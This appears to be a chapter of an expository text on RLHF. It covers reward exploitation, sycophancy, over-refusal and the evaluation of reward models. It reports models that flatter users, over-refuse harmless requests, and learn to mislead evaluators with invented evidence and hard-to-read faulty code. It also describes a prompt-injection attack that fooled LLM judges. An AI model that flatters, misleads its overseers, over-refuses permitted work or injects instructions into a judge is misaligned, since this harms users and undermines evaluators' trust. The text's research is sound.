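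The order of the training stages depends mainly on how easily a policy can exploit each reward. Checks on mathematics and code come first. Instruction following also comes early, even though it uses an AI judge, because the model already follows instructions fairly well and the judge leaves little to exploit. An open-ended preference reward carries the most risk, so the team uses it last to keep later stages from building on the errors it introduces.

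Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this order doesn't protect what the model learned earlier, since every stage changes the same parameters. They also say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled comparisons. Their reasoning is sound, but their results don't show how much worse a different order would have been.

### What further training costs

A model's outputs often lose diversity first. Suppose a model is equally likely to write stories on 100 themes, and the reward model scores one theme one point higher than the others. With the penalty weight at 1, the ideal policy chooses that theme 2.7% of the time. At 0.1, it does so 99.6% of the time. In Baldo and colleagues' experiment without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

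Some of this loss would happen even with a perfect reward model. If one story is slightly better than the others, a policy that maximizes the score writes that story every time. Raters who see one pair at a time won't notice the repetition, because no single answer looks wrong.

Calibration suffers for the same reason. When a calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 70%, it is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 0.5 points above its rivals and the penalty weight is 0.1, the ideal policy raises its probability to 99.7%, although the answer is no more likely to be correct.

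The third drawback is the alignment tax, a loss of skills that InstructGPT showed on reading and translation tests. In Rufus-Air the loss was small. Its score on one web search test fell from 54.0 to 51.4 during the RLHF stage, and two others hardly changed. Over the last two stages together, its score for fixing real software bugs fell from 67.8 to 65.6. RLHF raised its creative writing score from 38.6 to 53.0, although the official release built on the same base model scored higher, at 60.3. The maker of a general assistant would probably accept this trade, but the maker of a coding tool might not.

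## When raters approve of answers that are wrong or harmful

Even a reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly will reward bad answers if the raters prefer them. They may prefer a bad answer because they can't check it, or because it agrees with them. Users who rate their own conversations also judge an answer by how it feels at the time rather than by its results. In the chest-pain case, one rater overlooks the danger, and another notices it but prefers the reassuring answer because it seems kinder. The user who asked feels relieved, clicks the thumbs-up and doesn't see a doctor.

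Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The term doesn't include agreeing with a user who is right.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose 55% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2/0.05), or about 55. A model that flattered users 10% of the time before training would then do so 86% of the time, compared with 12% if β were 1.

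Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extended this reasoning to answers with many different scores. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let m1 be the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m0 the same average over its correcting answers. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m1/m0

Training therefore increases sycophancy on that prompt exactly when m1 is larger than m0, and a few unusual answers can determine which is larger. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and 1% score 1. Correcting answers have the higher average score, and with β at 1, training lowers the rate of agreement from 10% to 8.5%. With β at 0.1, the rare high-scoring answers account for almost all of m1, and training raises the rate from 10% to 96%. A developer who compared only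 the average scores would expect sycophancy to fall.

Strong objections from raters in a few pairs can lead a reward model to score agreement lower on average than the alternative, even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, the average log-odds of preferring agreement are −0.11.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts from mistaken users. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. Because the reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, a single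 average across all prompts would have hidden the problem.

### Errors that raters miss

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other raters looked for problems in these summaries, with no time limit, and found the planted flaw only 27% of the time.

Training on approval can make errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. They asked people to judge answers to 250 questions from each task, without telling them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The evaluators had 3 minutes for each passage question and 10 minutes for each program, and earned more for correct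 judgments.

For the passage questions, the researchers trained one reward model on people's ratings of arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. There weren't enough human ratings to train one for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Reward used | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
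|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Two easy program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Training barely made the models' answers more accurate. When a model was trained on ratings of arguments, evaluators misjudged its answers more than half the time. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't trying less hard.

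The models misled people without being told to. The question-answering models selected or invented evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers for actually being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This makes the flawed reward a much more likely cause than reinforcement learning itself.

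The tight time limits probably increased the errors, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. But the people whose ratings of arguments were used in training had no time limit, so more time doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. The problem may also be hard to detect automatically. A probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, had detected faulty code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but a similar probe did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary RLHF.

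### The preference for agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used those labels to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though truthfulness also helped. Any single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the flattery example is realistic.

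In another test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

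Later data suggests that the preference for agreement varies widely. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI judge to rate how strongly answers in three public datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

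| Claims | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple claim that raters generally reward flattery. But they didn't train a model on the data, and a model could learn from the valid claims that raters prefer agreement, then agree with invalid claims too.

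### Habits from earlier training

Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. They measured the correct answer's lead over a wrong one in log-probability, and how much of that lead disappeared when someone endorsed the wrong answer. A model switches to the wrong answer only if it loses the whole lead.

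Every base model already gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Later training increased the lead of the models' preferred answers over the alternatives by a factor of about 2 to 20, so the models changed their answers less often. But in most of them, the claims moved the log-probabilities at least as much as before, so fewer changed answers doesn't necessarily mean the models had become more resistant to sycophancy.

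When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, base models mostly kept the answer. The finished models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly. The tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training with DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in another model family, OLMo 2.

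These were mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The results still show that raters aren't responsible for all of a model's sycophancy, because training on examples of good answers can teach a model to back down before anyone compares its answers.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

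OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

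Adding a new thumbs signal can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the primary signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 points below the honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. The flattering answer's total is 0.06 points lower if the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the score, but 0.1 points higher if it makes up 50%. In the second case, with β at 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the flattering answer's odds by about 7.

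The usual tests before release didn't reveal the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who received the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had researched related problems, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. It released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

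OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early and announce even small changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

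The exact cause remains uncertain because OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals and called its explanation an early assessment. The A/B test is stronger evidence because users approved of a model that OpenAI judged harmful enough to withdraw. More ratings of the same kind would therefore not have prevented the release.

Long-term satisfaction is a better signal when users eventually find out that an answer was bad. But many never find out, including those who follow bad medical advice and happen to stay well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* article by Cheng and colleagues, whose title states that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". People who come to depend on a flattering model may report being satisfied with it for a long time.

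### Profiles and memory

OpenAI had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested for this effect in 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus but none of the newest models. Each model received a message designed to invite undue agreement, with or without a paragraph describing the fictional user who sent it.

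The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the effect fell to 3.9 points.

Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of the time with the most receptive users.

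The messages were meant to provoke sycophancy, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. Without a profile, the rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%, and some Claude models were close to zero. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking cites a study in which larger models were more sycophantic because they were better at inferring what users believe. The low rates show that more capable models don't have to be more sycophantic.

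### How well the remedies work

Expert raters should help most with factual errors, as in the chest-pain case. General experience is not enough, since the trained model in Wen and colleagues' study misled programmers who knew Python well. Experts can also notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers did, but this helps only if the developer lets their judgment outweigh good test results.

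AI-written critiques can help raters find errors. When Saunders and colleagues showed raters eight such critiques, the raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help, and took little extra time. The problems they reported were valid about as often, at 71% compared with 73% without help.

That improvement might not be enough for training. Suppose a misleading answer is so persuasive that raters choose it whenever they miss the flaw. It wins 73% of comparisons without critiques, a score gap of 1.0, and 55% with them, a gap of 0.2. Training magnified a gap of 0.2 in the flattery example too. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques in the 2022 study, so current models should do better. However, the researchers found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between the flaws they could detect and those they could explain.

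**Having someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers** might reduce the preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favor answers matching their own beliefs, which would do the most harm when the person who holds a misconception also judges the answer. The Chatbot Arena results fit this conjecture, because voters there judge answers to their own prompts and strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims, but the three datasets differ in many other ways. Using a separate rater can remove the effect of wanting to be agreed with, but that rater may share the user's ignorance. The raters in Sharma and colleagues' test had not written the prompts, and they still became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

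AI judges don't reliably avoid the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 of these rubrics, one at a time, and on rubrics that favored the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training on the original rubrics and 36.9% after training on their opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Developers should still read a rubric before training on it, even if the value it rewards sounds harmless.

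Developers can also reduce sycophancy by changing the input to the reward model. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The answers it selected were less sycophantic than those it selected without the request, and the change required no new human labels.

**A penalty for agreement** changes the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues proved that the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is to subtract β × log(m1/m0) from the score of every agreeing answer. In the 55% example, the penalty is 0.2 points. They did not test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose the best of several answers.

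The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Wang and colleagues expect simple penalties to remove phrases such as "you're right that", but not answers that subtly argue for the user's view and leave out the evidence against it.

### Preference and truth

The evidence on sycophancy best supports one of the four views of what limits preference training, the argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that preferences are the wrong target. Users liked the GPT-4o update, so a more accurate record of their preferences would have favored it even more. Asking for truth, or rewarding it directly, worked better in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues.

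But raters still have to recognize which answers are correct. Casper and colleagues make a convincing case for a built-in limit here, since raters missed more than half of the planted flaws even with AI-written critiques. Wen and colleagues could reward actual correctness only because they already had the correct answers.

How the data is built explains much of the remaining variation. The preference for agreement with the user almost disappears in the Community Alignment dataset, and some models rarely show it. Social choice theory is less useful for questions of fact.

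For the chest-pain question, a developer could have clinicians judge whether each answer gives safe advice, and ask ordinary users only which of the safe answers is clearer or kinder. The users' ratings would then improve the tone without rewarding the model for hiding the risk.

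## How to tell whether the training worked

Developers usually test a trained model by asking whether people, or an AI judge, like its answers. Casper and colleagues point out that developers also train the model on approval, so the test tends to miss the errors that training missed. In the chest-pain case, a model trained with β at 0.1 reassures the user 98% of the time, up from 50%. If new raters with the same tastes compare the two models, the new one wins about 55% of the time, counting identical answers as half a win. The developer would see an improvement, although the model now hardly ever mentions heart disease.

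A useful test has to make different errors from the training signal and be practical to repeat for each new version.

### Held-out comparisons

The easiest test is to set aside some comparisons before training and count how often the reward model predicts the rater's choice. Raters' random mistakes limit how high the score can be. If OpenAI's raters were each right about 84% of the time, as estimated earlier, even a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of their choices.

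Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons. Every model scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction of the raters' choices. The best reached 0.84 when the models were also given each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. The added inputs improved the predictions, but a reward that depends directly on length might be easier for a policy to exploit.

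Held-out comparisons also can't reveal a mistake that most raters share. A reward model that favors the reassuring chest-pain answer is scored as correct for each of the 60 raters who chose it.

### RewardBench 2

Benchmarks replace raters' choices with answers whose quality someone has checked, but they may not predict the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after RLHF.

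*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives 2025 results for the top-scoring reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

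| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognize | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that follows a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Whether the model should comply or refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
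| Focus | 495 | An answer that stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally good answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average of domains | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

One prompt in the ties domain asks for a color of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every correct color above every wrong answer, and it gets more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the right ones. A reward model that strongly prefers one correct color over the others could train a policy to name that color every time.

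Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The quality of the new benchmark's labels varies by domain. Programs checked the answers to precise instructions, and the researchers verified every math item by hand. Two AI models labeled the factuality answers and people only spot-checked them, so those labels may contain errors that AI judges share.

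To test whether the benchmark predicts useful results, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers that a Tülu 3 model had written to prompts from seven other tests. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. But best-of-16 sampling is weak optimization. Its KL divergence is only about 1.8 by the formula that Gao and colleagues used, so the reward model mostly has to rank answers that the policy already writes.

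The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The researchers trained the same Tülu 3 model with PPO, once with each of 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored close to the DPO version.

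Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different starting model than the policy. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training Tülu 3, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 descend from the same base model. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model rather than download the model itself. For RLHF, a benchmark score can help rule out a bad reward model but is a poor way to choose among good ones.

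### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts answers in the right order. A reward model could rank every pair correctly but score the better answer only 0.01 points higher. If both answers started out equally likely and β was 0.1, the ideal policy would write the better answer only 1.1 times as often as the worse one, so training would change the policy very little.

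Errors also differ in how much harm they do, and some of them help. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 20% of the time, and bad ones (−1) the rest of the time. The average reward is −0.62. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model in which training pushes an answer up in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The push is 0.016 for the excellent answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore settles on the mediocre answer first and can take a very long time to move away from it.

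If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1, training reinforces only the excellent answer. This error makes the reward model less accurate but helps training reach the excellent answer sooner. Some other errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes.

Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model to measure true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true quality stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. A modified measure that ignores probably harmless errors usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. The language models had at most 3 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to much larger ones.

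A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, differed by at most 0.6 points. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though the reward rose steadily in both cases.

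The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reasons reward models gave for correct verdicts with reference explanations. On questions from HelpSteer3, it judged the reasoning unsound in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and the reward model prefers the sympathetic answer because that answer has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

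This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but the direct comparison involved only two reward models. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, which may be why its rate of unsound reasoning was the lowest, at 5.6%. The reasons a model writes down may also not be what determined its verdict.

Some researchers are trying to build benchmarks that predict training results more accurately. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers individual preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do. For now, it is safer to run a short trial of reinforcement learning with the intended policy and inspect its answers.

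### AI-judged win rates

To test the policy itself, a developer can have an AI judge compare the policy's answers with a reference model's. AlpacaEval 2.0 does this with 805 prompts. Showing the judge each pair in both orders costs less than $17, at under a cent per comparison.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly a test can fail when a language model is the judge. The researchers built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. When the reply contained only self-praise or a request to win, GPT-4, the judge, preferred it less than 1% of the time. They then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions. It included an instruction to ignore the real answers and a fake task, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. GPT-4 evaluated the fake task instead of the real one and, because the two answers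 were identical, defaulted to its bias toward the answer in a particular position.

That reply won 76.8% of the time. The researchers then added a string of odd characters, which they had found by random search on other prompts:

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

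The null model won 76.9% of the time without AlpacaEval's correction for length, and more often with it, because the correction favored the model's short reply.

One of the researchers, posting on GitHub as xszheng2020 (2024), submitted the result to AlpacaEval in *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, and the maintainers merged it that October. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) still found the weakness in GPT-4o, which, when checking answers, accepted replies that were only punctuation up to 35% of the time. The researchers' own judges, trained to resist such replies, almost never accepted them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the prompt template and the choice of model.

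A developer can include a few null replies in every AI-judged test as a control, but a judge that rejects nonsense may still be bad at recognizing quality. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) recommends separate tests of whether a judge's output is valid, how it treats two identical answers, and how useful its verdicts are for the task. In one of the paper's studies, judging passed every check on identical answers but met neither of the strict standards for usefulness.

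Using the same judge for training and testing brings back the shared failure.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time.

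In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Chatbot Arena favored a few large companies. They found that companies could test unreleased models anonymously and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants this way before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

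They also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Training on such data can help a model's ranking. When Arena data rose from none to 70% of a model's training mix, its win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

Arena's operators, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. They also objected that the training experiment didn't measure real votes, because Arena-Hard-Auto uses an AI judge.

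The most technical disagreement was over how much a company can raise its top score by testing many variants. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants, and each score has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring variant will look about 20 points better than it is. The gain would be about 6 points with two variants and about 22 with 50.

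Singh and colleagues' simulation produced larger gains, but their paper gives conflicting figures. A summary box reports about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20 variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the simulation mixed random error with real differences between variants. They argued that leaderboards are partly meant to find the variant that people truly prefer. Their own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

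That figure is plausible. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the random error has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the gap was within the margin of error, but a company that can publish the higher score still benefits from it.

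New votes after release shrink this selection error. Adding as many new votes as old ones cuts a 20-point error to 10, and counting only the new votes removes it.

But collecting more votes doesn't correct for what voters like. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Since Arena's voters strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims, a company that keeps whichever variant wins the most votes could be selecting for sycophancy.

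Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began marking the scores of models first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* require a company that gives Arena users early access to a model to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Companies can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

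Arena has also added rankings that depend less on what voters like. According to its *Product Changelog*, it introduced a ranking for factual accuracy in July 2026, and in October an index of unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion by AI agents. But its AutoEvals, also introduced in July, rank models using reward models trained on users' votes, so they can reproduce the voters' biases and add errors of their own.

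Measures of behavior need checking too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a score for how well agents respond to correction. The score at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit until Arena changed the formula in September 2026.

### Live trials and direct checks

In a live trial, a developer gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Detecting a change of 2 percentage points in a thumbs-up rate near 50% takes about 10,000 ratings in each group. A large company can collect these quickly, but they measure only approval, and users liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw. Later behavior, such as whether people keep the code a model wrote, is better evidence, but it takes longer to collect, and the new model may harm users in the meantime.

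Programs or experts can check directly whether an answer is correct, instead of whether someone likes it. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval rose while correctness barely changed, so a developer who measured both would have noticed the problem.

The developer has to keep these tests out of training. A policy trained on them could learn to exploit their gaps, and the developer would not detect this by running the same tests again.

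Expert checks work best with two samples. If experts find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1%. To find rarer flaws, experts should also read the answers with the highest reward scores, although this second sample can't show how common a flaw is.

### A combination worth paying for

Suppose an approval test misses 60% of harmful updates and an expert check misses 20%. If their errors are independent, only 12% of harmful updates get past both. If a second approval test with the same blind spots replaced the expert check, 60% would still get through.

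The table gives rough costs for one round of testing. The expert cost assumes $50 per answer, and the other costs use the prices per comparison given earlier.

| Test | Size | Cost | Errors shared with training on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 805 pairs, both orders | Under $17 | Many, especially if the same judge supplied the training labels |
| Human comparisons | 1,000 pairs | $1,000 to over $10,000 | Most |
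| Programs with unused tests | Thousands of answers | Mainly computing | Few, but only for tasks a program can check |
| Experts | 300 random and 200 high-scoring answers | $25,000 | Some, where experts also miss the error |

The best way to evaluate a general assistant is to combine programming tasks scored by tests that weren't used in training, expert review in a few high-stakes subjects, and a modest number of human comparisons for tone and clarity. An AI judge can compare versions from day to day, and a small live trial can follow once the model has passed the other checks. The developer should report each result separately, as Janiak and colleagues did with their five measures.

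At these prices, the expert checks cost about 5% as much as the small data contract that Lambert describes. They would probably catch the chest-pain error. But on work that even experts can't judge reliably, such as the research proposals in *TASTE*, the tests are much more likely to be wrong about the same cases, and paying for more opinions may add little.

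## Helpfulness, refusals and safety

A model that answers the chest-pain question with "I can't give medical advice" won't wrongly blame stress, but the user also won't learn that the symptom can signal heart disease. Declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal. It is the most visible drawback of safety training, and researchers disagree about how much of it developers can avoid. They also disagree about how safe preference training can make a model, especially one that works as an agent.

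### Why raters reward evasion

To collect its 2022 harmlessness data, Anthropic had raters try to provoke bad behavior and pick the more harmful of two answers at each turn. An early model trained on this data gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive message. For example, it recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

Bai and colleagues explain that when replies are judged only on harm, "I can't answer that" is close to the best possible answer. The model only has to recognize a sensitive request to give this answer, which is easier than learning to be helpful. A better reply would explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to change the user's mind. But raters kept choosing the more harmful answer, so the conversations got worse as they went on, and the data rarely included good replies after the first turn. Optimization then magnifies any preference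 for refusing, as it does for flattery.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa, so the two sets of labels conflict. Training on both worked much better, particularly in large models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness in the loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

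Anthropic later tried to remove the evasion by changing the labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Constitutional AI* that their raters had rewarded evasive answers, and that a single objectionable request could make the earlier assistant evasive for the rest of a conversation. The new model, trained with AI labels for harmlessness, explained its objections, and raters judged it less harmful than the older models at the same level of helpfulness. However, Anthropic told these raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the older models were trained on data that rewarded evasion. The improvement may therefore owe as much to the new standard as to the AI labels.

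### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta tried to avoid the conflict between helpfulness and safety by training a separate reward model for each. Its safety raters followed written guidelines to pick the safest answer. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta combined the two scores. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

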